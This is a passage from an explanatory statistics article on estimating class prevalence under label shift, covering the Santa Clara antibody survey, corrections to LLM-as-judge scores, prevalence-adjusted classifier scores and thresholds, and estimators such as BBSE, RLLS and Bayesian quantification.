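| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98.3% | 57 | −0.3% |

If the test's specificity were 98.5%, it would produce all fifty positives even in a county where nobody had ever been infected. Uncertainty about specificity also accounts for about 72% of the unweighted estimate's variance under the variance formula, compared with 27% for the positive rate and 1% for sensitivity. The survey was eight times the size of the sample used to estimate specificity, so testing more old blood samples would have improved the estimate much more than testing more residents.

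Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would reduce their weighted estimate from 2.8% to less than 1%, with an interval that included zero. But they also reported intervals that supposedly accounted for uncertainty about specificity, and the lowest of these began at 1.8%. Gelman and Carpenter attribute this inconsistency to an error in applying the delta method, the technique behind the variance formula. When they fitted their Bayesian model to the unweighted counts, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%.

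At the end of April, Bendavid and colleagues issued a revision with much more validation data. They pooled 13 sets of samples (3,324 specimens) to estimate specificity and three sets (157 specimens) to estimate sensitivity. The specificity estimate was still 99.5%, but its interval had narrowed to 99.2–99.7%. The unweighted prevalence estimate was 1.2% (interval 0.7–1.8%), and the weighted estimate was 2.8% (interval 1.3–4.7%).

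Pooling the 13 sets answers the objection only if the test has the same specificity everywhere. Gelman and Carpenter point out that the sets disagree by more than chance would explain, so pooling them makes the specificity look more certain than it is. They instead let the error rates vary from study to study, and treated the Santa Clara survey as one more study with its own unknown rates. With weak priors on how much the rates could vary, the interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 16%. The upper end was implausibly high because there were only three studies of sensitivity, too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections. Stronger priors kept the rates closer together and narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

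Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with the original estimates and also with almost no infections. Other evidence from the San Francisco Bay Area in the same month points towards the low end. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 387 hospital patients admitted for non-respiratory reasons (0.26%) and one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%). Neither group was a random sample of residents, but the Santa Clara sample wasn't either. People who suspected they had had COVID-19 had more reason to answer an advertisement for a free antibody test, and correcting for sensitivity and specificity cannot remove that bias.

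### Sensitivity measured on the sickest patients

The Santa Clara survey had a second problem, which would have pushed the estimate in the other direction. Measuring sensitivity requires people who certainly had the disease, and early in an epidemic those are mostly people who were ill enough to be tested. The first version of the survey used 37 patients from Stanford Hospital and 85 clinically confirmed patients from the manufacturer's data. The Stanford patients had also tested positive for antibodies on another test, which excluded anyone with too few antibodies to detect.

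The survey participants were well enough to travel to a drive-through site. If mild infections leave fewer antibodies, the test would miss more of them than the validation data suggest. Sensitivity already differed between the two validation groups, at 68% (25 of the 37 Stanford patients) and 92% (78 of the manufacturer's 85). At a specificity of 99.5%, lowering the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 40% would raise the unweighted estimate from 1.3% to 2.5%.

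A classifier's sensitivity can also change between hospitals. Suppose the first hospital measured a sensitivity of 0.80 on severe cases, but the second hospital's ill patients have milder disease and the classifier catches only 60% of them. If the true prevalence there is 20%, the positive rate is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 20%, and the formula gives (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 14%. The change in sensitivity violates the label shift assumption, and the standard error does not include the resulting bias because it measures only the chance error in each sample.

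### Language models that grade other models

Since 2025 several researchers have applied the same correction to large language models that judge other models' answers. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and they often report the share of answers the judge accepts as if it were the model's accuracy. Here a correct answer corresponds to an ill patient, the judge to the test, and the model's accuracy to the prevalence.

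Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, while a model with an accuracy of 90% would score only 84%. The raw scores are too high for models whose accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it, so they understate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

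Researchers tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and they used a random 10% of the human votes to measure its error rates. Over 100 repetitions, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

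Someone with a fixed number of human labels could skip the judge and have people grade a random sample of the model's answers. Lee and colleagues found that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than human grading alone, even with unlimited judged answers. When both are 90%, the judge helps only if the model's accuracy is between roughly 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

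The correction is most useful when one set of labels can be reused many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs were similar in a study of scientific peer review. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct the totals. They list as a limitation the assumption that the rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

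The formula may also waste information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer estimators, including a version of *prediction-powered inference*, and according to Fiedler's summary found the newer methods more efficient. The basic form of prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score and adds the average gap between true labels and scores in the labelled data. Lee and colleagues reply that this goes wrong if the labelled data have a different prevalence. In the running example it would give 0.24 + (0.10 − 0.17) = 17% instead of 20%. The newer methods are better with fresh labels from the target data, but for old labels from a population with another prevalence, Rogan and Gladen's formula is safer as long as the error rates have stayed the same.

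When a language model is the judge, its error rates often differ between the models it grades. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

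Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem between successive versions of coding agents, programs that use a language model to fix software. Li compared judges' verdicts with the results of running the software's tests, for 20 pairs of versions on 250 tasks. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction can increase the error because it divides by J, which enlarges any shift in the positive rate caused by a change in the error rates. Li recommends grading a sample of both versions' current outputs instead. Even then, with 80 labelled tasks, the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

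## How should scores and decision thresholds change once the new prevalence is known?

If the second hospital trusts its estimate that 20% of its patients are ill, it can update every patient's score without retraining the classifier or looking inside it.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(x|y) times the prevalence, and under label shift only the prevalence differs between the two hospitals. For each class, this gives

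new score = old score × importance weight / sum of these products over all classes

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the formula in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) and describe it as already well known. In the running example, the weights are 2 for illness and 0.89 for health. Multiplying a patient's scores of 0.40 for illness and 0.60 for health by these weights gives 0.80 and 0.53. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.33, gives new scores of 0.60 for illness and 0.40 for health.

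With two classes, the adjustment is easier to make using odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. It multiplies everyone's odds by 2/0.89 = 2.25. Scores in the middle move the most. A score of 0.40 rises to 0.60, while 0.05 rises only to 0.11 and 0.95 only to 0.98.

The same factor works for hard outputs. At the first hospital, the odds that a flagged patient is ill are 80 to 90, or 0.89. Multiplying by 2.25 gives odds of 2, which is the 67% probability from the table of patients. Sensitivity and specificity are still 0.80 and 0.90 because the classifier flags the same patients as before.

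The old scores must be calibrated on the source data, and the source prevalence used in the weights must match the one the scores reflect. Developers often train on artificially balanced data, as in Saerens and colleagues' example of a case-control study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people. If the classifier had been trained on such data and not recalibrated, moving to a prevalence of 20% would divide the odds by four and lower a score of 0.40 to 0.14.

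### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm. If a patient's probability of illness is p, flagging costs 1 − p on average (in units of one false alarm) and not flagging costs r × p. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.50. If a missed case is nine times as bad, it is 0.10. The cut-off does not depend on prevalence, so a hospital that adjusts its scores for the new prevalence can keep the same cut-off.

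A hospital that cannot change the scores can instead move the cut-off by dividing the cut-off's odds by 2.25. A cut-off of 0.50 on the adjusted scores corresponds to 0.31 on the old ones, and 0.10 corresponds to 0.047. If the hospital kept the cut-off at 0.10 on the old scores, it would not flag some patients whose real probability of illness was as high as 20%. That would be appropriate only if a missed case were just four times as bad as a false alarm.

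If the hospital lowers the cut-off on the old scores, or keeps the cut-off and raises the scores, it flags more patients, both ill and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The values of 0.80 and 0.90 were measured at the old cut-off, so the hospital has to measure sensitivity and specificity again on source data before it next estimates prevalence from its positive rate.

Even when a classifier gives only a flag and no score, the best decision can change with prevalence. At the first hospital, 47% of flagged patients are ill, so someone who only wanted to minimize errors would ignore the flags and call everyone healthy, which is right for 90% of patients instead of 89%. At the second hospital, the same person would follow the flags, which is right for 88% of patients instead of 80%.

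### When the ranking of patients stays the same

The adjustment multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. A hospital that uses the scores only to decide whom to examine first gains nothing from it. The adjustment also leaves the AUROC, a common measure of a classifier's quality, unchanged. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Label shift itself doesn't change the AUROC either, because the AUROC compares one patient from each class, however common the classes are.

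The adjustment can change the order of patients in two cases. First, if someone pools patients from both hospitals and adjusts only the second hospital's scores, a patient there with an old score of 0.40 moves ahead of a patient at the first hospital with 0.45. Second, with three or more classes, the order can change even within one hospital. Suppose the class weights are 1, 2 and 0.5, and two patients have the scores (0.40, 0.60, 0) and (0.35, 0.05, 0.60). For the first class, the first patient's score falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and the second patient's rises from 0.35 to 0.47, because the first patient's main alternative diagnosis has become more common and the second's has become rarer.

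### A satellite image with eleven kinds of land

Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker tested the adjustment on a satellite image of 1.44 million pixels in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2001). They trained a logistic regression on 200 pixels from each of 11 kinds of land, then classified the rest of the image. Although each kind was equally common in the training data, cultivated fields covered 29.7% of the image and coniferous forest only 0.1%.

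Estimating the new prevalences from the scores with the EM algorithm, then adjusting the scores to match, reduced the error rate from 33.6% to 27.8%. Adjusting with the true prevalences would have reduced it to 27.5%, so errors in the estimates added only 0.3 percentage points.

But the gain came from two common classes, and eight of the 11 classes got worse:

| Kind of land | Share of image | Error before | Error after |
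|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous urban areas | 23.1% | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| Cultivated fields | 29.7% | 33.1% | 26.8% |
| Pastures | 15.0% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Railways | 0.2% | 25.2% | 49.3% |
| Roads | 0.7% | 32.2% | 75.9% |

The adjustment worked as intended here. Discontinuous urban areas are 33 times as common as roads, so a doubtful pixel is probably not a road, and calling it urban reduces total errors. Someone mapping roads would have to weight missed roads more heavily than other errors. The same applies to a rare disease, because the adjustment may suppress the diagnosis that matters most.

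Saerens and colleagues found similar gains on three medical datasets, where they trained neural networks on balanced data and tested them at a prevalence of 20%. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. The breast cancer classifier had less room to improve because it already made few errors.

### Retraining on weighted examples

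The alternative is to retrain the classifier, multiplying each source case's contribution to the training loss by its class's importance weight. On average, the weighted loss on source data equals the ordinary loss on target data, so in theory this trains the classifier for the new population. Weighting makes a real difference when the model is too simple to fit the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curved pattern. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and weighting influences where they fall in a way that adjusting the scores afterwards can't.

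A deep neural network can often classify all its training cases correctly, which leaves no training errors for class weights to shift from one class to another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks classified images as dogs about as often as unweighted ones did. Their predictions on individual images also matched one another about as often as those of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

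Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the effect of importance weights on linear classifiers. Once the classifier separates the two classes, further training on the usual losses pushes the boundary towards the position with the widest gap on either side. The weights only change how fast it gets there. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why the final position stays the same. Weighting a case by three is like including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change where the widest gap is.

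There are several ways to restore the effect, but none is as simple as using the importance weights and training as usual:

- **Stopping early.** Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights it needed 183 steps to begin telling the two rare digits apart. With weights it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions end up with the same solution.
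- **Penalising large parameters.** L2 regularisation, which does this, restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting that has nothing to do with prevalence.
- **Changing the loss.** Wang and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which falls exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident. A loss that falls more slowly improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. However, their theory favours weights close to the cube of the usual ones, so a class that is ten times too rare would get a weight of about 1,000.
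- **Leaving cases out.** Byrd and Lipton found that removing training cases does affect the final network. To get from 10% to 20% ill, the first hospital would have to discard 500 of its 900 healthy patients.

Despite these results, weighting may sometimes work in practice. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes for the effect to settle in BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four. Still, adjusting the outputs is the better default for a deep network under label shift. It takes one multiplication per class, works on a vendor's product, and is easy to undo if the estimate is wrong.

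### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

*Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set is built to contain the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%, called the *coverage*. For labelled source cases that were not used in training, the method computes how badly the true label fits the classifier's scores, for example as 1 minus the score of the true class. It then sets a threshold so that about 90% of these values fall below it. A new patient's set contains every label whose value is at or below the threshold.

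The 90% coverage is an average over classes, so it depends on prevalence. If the sets contain the true label for 92% of healthy patients and 72% of ill ones, coverage is 90% at the first hospital and 88% at the second. At a prevalence of 50%, coverage would be 82%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct this by applying importance weights to the source cases when they set the threshold. In the example, each ill patient would count as 2 and each healthy one as 0.89. If the weights are exactly right, the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size. If they are estimates, it holds only in the limit of infinite data.

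Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a method that needs no weights. It chooses a separate threshold for each class so that the prediction sets cover 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. Overall coverage is then also 90%, whatever the mix of ill and healthy patients. But the sets tend to be larger, and every class needs enough labelled cases of its own. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that with only two classes, many patients may get the set "ill or healthy", which doesn't help a doctor, and that calibrated probabilities may be more useful.

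Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, account for the uncertainty in estimated weights. In their simulation with 100 source and 100 target cases, prediction sets based on a single estimate of the weights fell clearly short of 90% coverage. Their method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted-label rate, finds the region of weights compatible with those intervals, and uses the largest threshold that any weights in the region would require. If the region contains the true weights with probability 99%, prediction sets built for 90% coverage have at least 89% coverage, even in small samples.

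The guarantee still requires label shift. When Li and colleagues used driving images from Singapore as source data and from Boston as target data, coverage fell below 90% even with the true weights, so the images within each class had probably changed too. Their wider sets stayed above 90%, but only because the allowance for sampling error also absorbed some of this other change, and that allowance shrinks as the samples grow. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that no method without target labels can find the right threshold for every class under every possible shift.

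### Adjusting to the wrong prevalence

The 95% interval around the second hospital's prevalence estimate ran from 12.3% to 27.6%. Over that range, an old score of 0.40 corresponds to an adjusted score between 0.46 and 0.70.

To see what this does to decisions, suppose the scores come from a measurement that follows a bell curve among healthy patients and another of the same width among ill ones. If the two averages are 2.12 standard deviations apart, one possible cut-off has the familiar sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. With equal costs, the hospital adjusts the scores to some assumed prevalence and flags everyone above 0.50. It makes the following numbers of errors per 1,000 patients:

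| Assumed prevalence | Errors if 10% are ill | Errors if 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no adjustment) | 65 | 112 |
| 20% | 73 | 103 |
| 40% | 114 | 123 |

Adjusting for a rise in prevalence from 20% to 40% avoids nine errors if the rise is real, but causes eight if prevalence is still 20%.

Saerens and colleagues therefore advise adjusting only after a test finds a significant change, as do Lipton and colleagues. In a simulation by Saerens and colleagues where the prevalence had not changed, adjusting lowered accuracy only from 87.0% to 86.9%. The bell curves suggest that sample size matters most. If prevalence is still 10% and the hospital estimates it from 500 target patients, a typical error of 3.7 percentage points causes only one or two extra mistakes per 1,000 patients. With 50 target patients, the typical error is about eight points, which causes about five extra mistakes if the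 estimate is too high and 15 if it is too low. A test rarely gives a significant result in a sample that small unless the shift is large, so waiting for one prevents most harmful corrections. However, until the test detects a real doubling of prevalence, the hospital also makes the nine errors that adjusting would have avoided.

Waiting for a significant test result does not help if the change is real but is not label shift. The bad scanner would produce a significant result just as a doubled prevalence would, and the hospital would then raise its estimate of a flagged patient's probability of illness to 67% when the true figure had fallen to 33%.

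## How do confusion-matrix estimators work with many classes?

With two classes, a single equation converts the positive rate into a prevalence. More classes require solving a system of equations, one for each label. Lipton and colleagues call their method for this *black-box shift estimation* (BBSE). They learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966.

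### From label rates to weights

Suppose we want to know how often the target cases receive label i. Each class contributes in proportion to its prevalence:

target rate of label i = sum over classes j of (share of class j that gets label i) × (target prevalence of j)

Under label shift, the share of class j that gets label i is the same as in the source data. The target prevalence of j is its source prevalence times its importance weight, w_j. Therefore

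target rate of label i = sum over classes j of (share of all source cases that belong to j and get label i) × w_j

Let M be the table of those source shares, and r the list of target label rates. Then r = Mw, and the weights are w = M⁻¹r. For the two hospitals, M comes straight from the 1,000 source patients:

0.08 × w(ill) + 0.09 × w(healthy) = 0.24

0.02 × w(ill) + 0.81 × w(healthy) = 0.76

The solution is 2 for illness and 0.89 for health. Multiplying by the source prevalences gives 20% and 80%.

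BBSE rests on the same three assumptions as the proof for detection:

1. The data follow label shift.
2. Every class in the target data also occurs in the source data.
3. M is invertible.

None of these assumptions requires the classifier to be accurate, unbiased or calibrated. If it labels too many patients ill, M records how many, and solving the equations removes the excess. Even a classifier that labeled every ill patient healthy and every healthy patient ill would give perfect estimates. The rates at which the classifier predicts each label must differ between classes and stay the same from source to target. The first assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because the derivation uses only these rates. If the backgrounds of the scans change but don't affect the classifier's predictions, BBSE still works.

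### Three classes, two of them hard to tell apart

Suppose a classifier sorts cases into classes A, B and C, which were equally common in the source data. The table shows how often the classifier assigns each label to cases from each true class, and how often it assigns each label in the target data.

| Label | True A | True B | True C | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
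| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

This matrix is simple enough to solve by hand, though a computer would normally invert it. Let a, b and c be the target prevalences. The classifier labels 10% of both B and C cases as A, so 0.24 = 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) and a = 0.2. Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives 0.06 = 0.3(b − c), so b − c = 0.2. Since b + c = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The weights are 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9.

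The first step divides by 0.7, which multiplies noise in the rate of label A by 1.4. The second step divides by 0.3, which multiplies noise in the difference between labels B and C by 3.3. With 500 target cases and a confusion matrix that is known exactly, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for A, 6.7 for B and 6.6 for C. Most of the error in B and C comes from shifting cases between them, so an estimate that is too high for B is usually too low for C.

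Errors in the confusion matrix can distort the estimates more. Suppose there were only 50 labelled cases each of B and C, and the classifier labelled five more B cases as C, and five more C cases as B, than expected. The measured rates would be 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.6 and 0.3, so the second step would divide by 0.1. The same target rates would then give 70% for B and 10% for C.

Invertibility is also harder to judge by eye with many classes. Lipton and colleagues write that it holds in the typical case where each label is more common among its own class than among any other. This is always enough for two or three classes, but not for four:

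| Label | True 1 | True 2 | True 3 | True 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Although each predicted label here is most common in its own class, an equal mix of classes 1 and 2 produces the four labels at rates of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and so does an equal mix of classes 3 and 4. These two populations are therefore indistinguishable from their predicted labels, however much data is available.

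A safer check is the *smallest singular value* of M, written σ. It is the least that the label rates can move when the weights change by one unit. It is zero if M is not invertible. In the example with A, B and C it is 0.1, because raising B's weight and lowering C's by the same amount moves the label rates only a tenth as far.

### How large can the error be?

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true weights as both samples grow. They also bound the error for finite samples. If n is the number of labelled source cases, m the number of target cases and k the number of classes, then with near certainty

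sum of squared errors in the weights ≤ (80/σ²) × [(sum of squared weights) × log n / n + k × log m / m]

provided that n is larger than 80 × log n / σ².

- **Sample sizes.** Source and target data have separate terms, so, as with two classes, more unlabelled cases cannot make up for a small labelled sample.
- **Size of the shift.** A class that has become 20 times as common adds 400 to the sum of squared weights. This sum multiplies only the source term, because a large weight magnifies any error in the class's column of M. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend labelling equal numbers from each class if nobody knows what the target data will look like.
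- **Number of classes.** The target term grows in proportion to k.
- **Smallest singular value.** Halving σ quadruples the bound, so it takes roughly four times as many cases to compensate. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the source prevalence of the rarest class.

The bound shows how these quantities affect the error, but it isn't useful for choosing a sample size. In the three-class example, it applies only with at least about 91,000 labelled cases. With 100,000 source and 100,000 target cases, it allows a combined error of 2.4 in weights that are between 0.6 and 1.5, whereas the usual large-sample approximation gives a typical error of about 0.03.

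### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test the estimates, Lipton and colleagues trained a small network on half of their MNIST training images and measured its confusion matrix on the other half. They kept the ten digits equally common in the source data and drew target prevalences from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the classes are. At α = 10 the shifts were mild, and at α = 0.1 a few digits made up most of the target data.

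*Kernel mean matching* chooses weights that make the source images as a whole resemble the target images. In experiments, BBSE's error fell faster than kernel mean matching's as the samples grew. Kernel mean matching also has to build and invert a table with one row and one column for every image, which limited the experiments with it to about 8,000 images.

They then retrained the network with the estimated weights. Kernel mean matching was too slow on CIFAR-10, so there they compared the weighted network only with an unweighted one. They either set the prevalence of one class to values between 0% and 100% or drew all ten prevalences at random. They report that weighting improved predictions on both datasets. However, the CIFAR-10 networks were trained for only ten passes through the data, and class weights have their strongest effect early in training.

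With very little data, BBSE did worse than the unweighted network, because it could use only half of the labelled cases to train the initial classifier. A hospital that already has a classifier avoids this problem, since it can use all its labelled cases for the confusion matrix.

### Repairing a weak matrix

If a classifier never predicts a rare class, average scores can replace the counts in M, as they can in detection. Each entry of r is then the average score for that class on the target data. This version, *BBSE-soft*, can also help when classes differ in their scores but not in their predicted labels. If some classes are still indistinguishable, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them or using a pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest weights among those that fit equally well.

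Merging B and C in the three-class example leaves a two-class problem, and the estimate for A is still 20%. This works because the classifier mislabels B cases and C cases as A at the same rate, 10%. If it mislabeled 30% of C cases as A, the false-A rate of the merged class would depend on its unknown mix of B and C. Merging is therefore safest for classes that the classifier cannot distinguish at all.

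Noise can also make a weight negative, especially for a class that is rare in the target data. Retraining with a negative weight would reward the network without limit for getting that class wrong, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. If σ falls below a chosen threshold, they set every weight to 1, which applies no correction.

They also suggest choosing among several classifiers by the size of σ, which requires only source data. In their MNIST experiment, both σ and the power to detect shifts grew as they trained the network for longer.

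### Pulling the weights towards 1

*Regularized Learning under Label Shifts*, or RLLS, replaces the choice between full correction and none with something more gradual. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, estimate θ = w − 1, the amount by which each weight differs from no shift. If s is the list of source label rates, they choose the θ that minimises

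‖Mθ − (r − s)‖ + Δ × ‖θ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first term measures how badly the proposed shift explains the change in label rates, and the second penalises large shifts. In theory, Δ should be an upper limit on the error in the measured matrix. The final weights are 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 (ignore the estimate) and 1 (use it in full).

Because neither length is squared, the penalty has no effect when Δ, the possible error in the matrix, is smaller than σ, the strength of the matrix's weakest signal. Moving θ away from the BBSE solution worsens the fit by at least σ times the distance moved, but reduces the penalty by at most Δ times that distance. In the three-class example, where σ is 0.1, setting Δ to 0.05 would return exactly the BBSE weights.

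The error bound for RLLS improves on the one for BBSE in three ways. It requires no minimum sample size, its target term no longer grows in proportion to the number of classes, and it measures the size of the shift with θ instead of w, where θ is zero when there is no shift.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also derive a rough rule for λ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it sets λ to 1 if the number of target cases is at least

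1 / [θ_max² × (σ − 1/√n)²]

and to 0 otherwise, where θ_max is the largest shift that the user expects. With 1,000 labelled cases and a shift as large as the one in the three-class example, the threshold is about 500 target cases. For a shift half that size, it is about 2,000.

They tested intermediate values of λ on MNIST, using 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits each made up only 1%, and target data with equal numbers of every digit. With very few target images, ignoring the weights gave the best accuracy. A partial correction was best between 10 and 500 target images, and the full correction was best above 1,000. When the initial classifier was worse, more target images were needed before the full correction was worth using.

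In larger experiments, mostly with 10,000 source and 10,000 target images, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that RLLS outperformed BBSE to varying degrees. For large shifts, its weight error was as little as a tenth that of the other methods, and its accuracy was up to 20% higher. They obtained these gains with Δ set to one hundredth of the value the theory recommends, and they suggest choosing Δ by cross-validation. In some cases the unweighted classifier beat both methods. They draw no general conclusion about real data, which usually violate the label shift assumption to some extent.

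### Estimates that include their own uncertainty

RLLS still returns a single set of weights, so a user cannot tell that the weight for A is reliable and those for B and C are not. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2024) extends to many classes the approach that Gelman and Carpenter used for antibody tests. It estimates both the target prevalences and the whole confusion matrix from counts of the labels that the classifier assigned to each source class and to the target data.

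This method never inverts the matrix. If the classifier cannot separate two classes, the range of plausible prevalences for each stays wide. Ziegler and Czyż demonstrate this with three classes. The classifier labels the first class correctly 96% of the time, but it labels the second and third correctly only 50% of the time and confuses each with the other 48% of the time. In the target data, the true prevalences were 60%, 30% and 10%. From 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled cases, BBSE returned negative prevalences. This is unsurprising, because it divides the difference between the predicted frequencies of the last two classes by 0.02. Even with a perfectly known confusion matrix, the standard error of the difference between their prevalences would be about 144 percentage points. The Bayesian estimate was precise for the first class and for the sum of the other two, but the split between those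 two remained uncertain.

When Ziegler and Czyż compared only the single best estimates in simulations, their Bayesian method and BBSE had similar errors in most settings. The Bayesian method did better when the classifier had fewer labels than there were classes, because it could still estimate the classes that the labels distinguished. Both methods also tolerated small violations of label shift. With a classifier that was 85% accurate on source cases, the typical error stayed modest as long as accuracy on target cases was within five percentage points of that.

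In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) tested whether prevalence intervals for two classes contain the true value as often as they should, using simulated data and three collections of online reviews. For each sample size, they built 1,010 test sets with prevalences from 0% to 100%. The Bayesian intervals were generally narrower than bootstrap intervals and still contained the true prevalence at close to the stated rate.

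Igiraneza and colleagues' own method, Precise Quantifier, produced even narrower intervals. It sorts the labelled cases by score into four groups of equal size and treats the groups as four labels, which keeps more of the information in the score than a yes or no does. The width of its intervals depended on how well the classifier separated the classes and on the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled samples. However, they tested 50% intervals, so their results are weak evidence of whether a 95% interval is wide enough.

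With 100 classes, the labelled data may contain only a few dozen cases of each. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) tries to compensate by sharing information between similar classes. The method builds a graph that links each class to its nearest neighbours, usually according to how a language model represents the class names, so "car" might be linked to "bus". The prior assumes that linked classes have similar prevalences and that the classifier assigns linked labels at similar rates. If flu and colds were linked and only flu became more common, the prior would pull the estimate for flu down and the one for colds up. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph fades as the samples grow.

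Kimura measured the confusion matrix on 5,000 images, which is only 50 per class on CIFAR-100, and estimated prevalences in 10,000 target images. The table shows the sum of the absolute errors in all the prevalences, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

| Dataset | Classes | BBSE | RLLS | Graph-smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
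| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100, adjusting the classifier's scores with these estimates gave an accuracy of 69.0% for BBSE, 71.2% for RLLS and 78.3% for the graph-smoothed method. The graph-smoothed method also beat maximum likelihood on all three datasets.

These results need independent confirmation. For the EM algorithm on CIFAR-100, Kimura reports an error of 2.10, which is impossible if the estimates are valid prevalences. The CIFAR-10 error of 0.025 is also surprisingly low. Counting the true labels of 10,000 randomly drawn images would give an average error of about 0.021, which leaves little room for the classifier's mistakes. The prior assumes that similar classes are equally common, but the target prevalences on both CIFAR datasets followed the numbering of the classes, which gave similar classes no particular reason to be equally common. The comparison covers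 only point estimates and accuracy, so it does not test whether the method's intervals contain the true prevalences as often as they should.

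## How does maximum likelihood use the full scores?

A hard confusion matrix counts a patient who scores 0.51 for illness the same as one who scores 0.99, because both get the label "ill". BBSE-soft uses the scores, but only their averages. *Maximum likelihood label shift* (MLLS) uses each patient's scores separately and chooses the prevalences that make the whole set of target scores most likely.

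### What one patient's score says about prevalence

Under label shift, nobody needs a statistical model of the scans to do this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of seeing a particular scan in the target data equals its probability in the source data multiplied by

score for ill × weight of ill + score for healthy × weight of healthy

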